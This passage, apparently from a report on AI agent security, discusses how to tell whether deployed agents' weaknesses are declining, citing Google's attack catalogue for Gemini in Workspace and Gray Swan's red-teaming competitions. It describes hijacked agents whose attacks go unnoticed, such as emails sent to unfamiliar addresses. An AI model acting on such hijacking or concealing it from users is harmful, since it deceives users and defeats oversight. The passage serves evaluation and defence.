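When people find a weakness in an agent already in use, the developer knows that testing missed it. A drop in these discoveries would suggest that fewer weaknesses remain, but only if people kept looking equally hard. If reports fall from 12 in one quarter to six the next, and the number of people testing the agent also halves, each person is still finding as many weaknesses on average.

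Google says it catalogues new attacks on Gemini in Workspace, its office software, through internal and external programmes. A catalogue like this could show whether discoveries were slowing if it recorded when each attack was found, in which version of the agent, and after how much searching. Without the version, a developer couldn't tell a weakness that testing had missed from one that a later update had introduced.

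Repeated public competitions could provide similar evidence under more controlled conditions. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* describes the company's plans for quarterly rounds with new scenarios and the latest models. New scenarios stop developers from training on the test, but they make rounds harder to compare, since attackers might succeed less often only because the scenarios are harder. Gray Swan could address this by reusing a few secret scenarios in every round.

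The most serious gap is that users may never notice a successful attack. Suppose users notice one hijacking in ten, and then an update makes the agent's summaries smoother, so users notice only one in twenty. Reports would fall by half even if the agent were hijacked just as often. Gray Swan makes concealment its main concern for this reason. Developers can look for some of the missing cases by checking tool traces for signs such as emails to addresses the user has never written to, though a trace won't always show whether the user wanted the email sent.

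None of the agent studies described so far followed an agent after release to see how many weaknesses its testers had missed. A developer could make this check possible by publishing an estimate at release, such as a 0.8% chance that the next test would reveal a new kind of failure, and defining what counts as a new kind. If later tests by other people found new kinds in 5% of cases, readers would know that the estimate was too low and roughly by how much.
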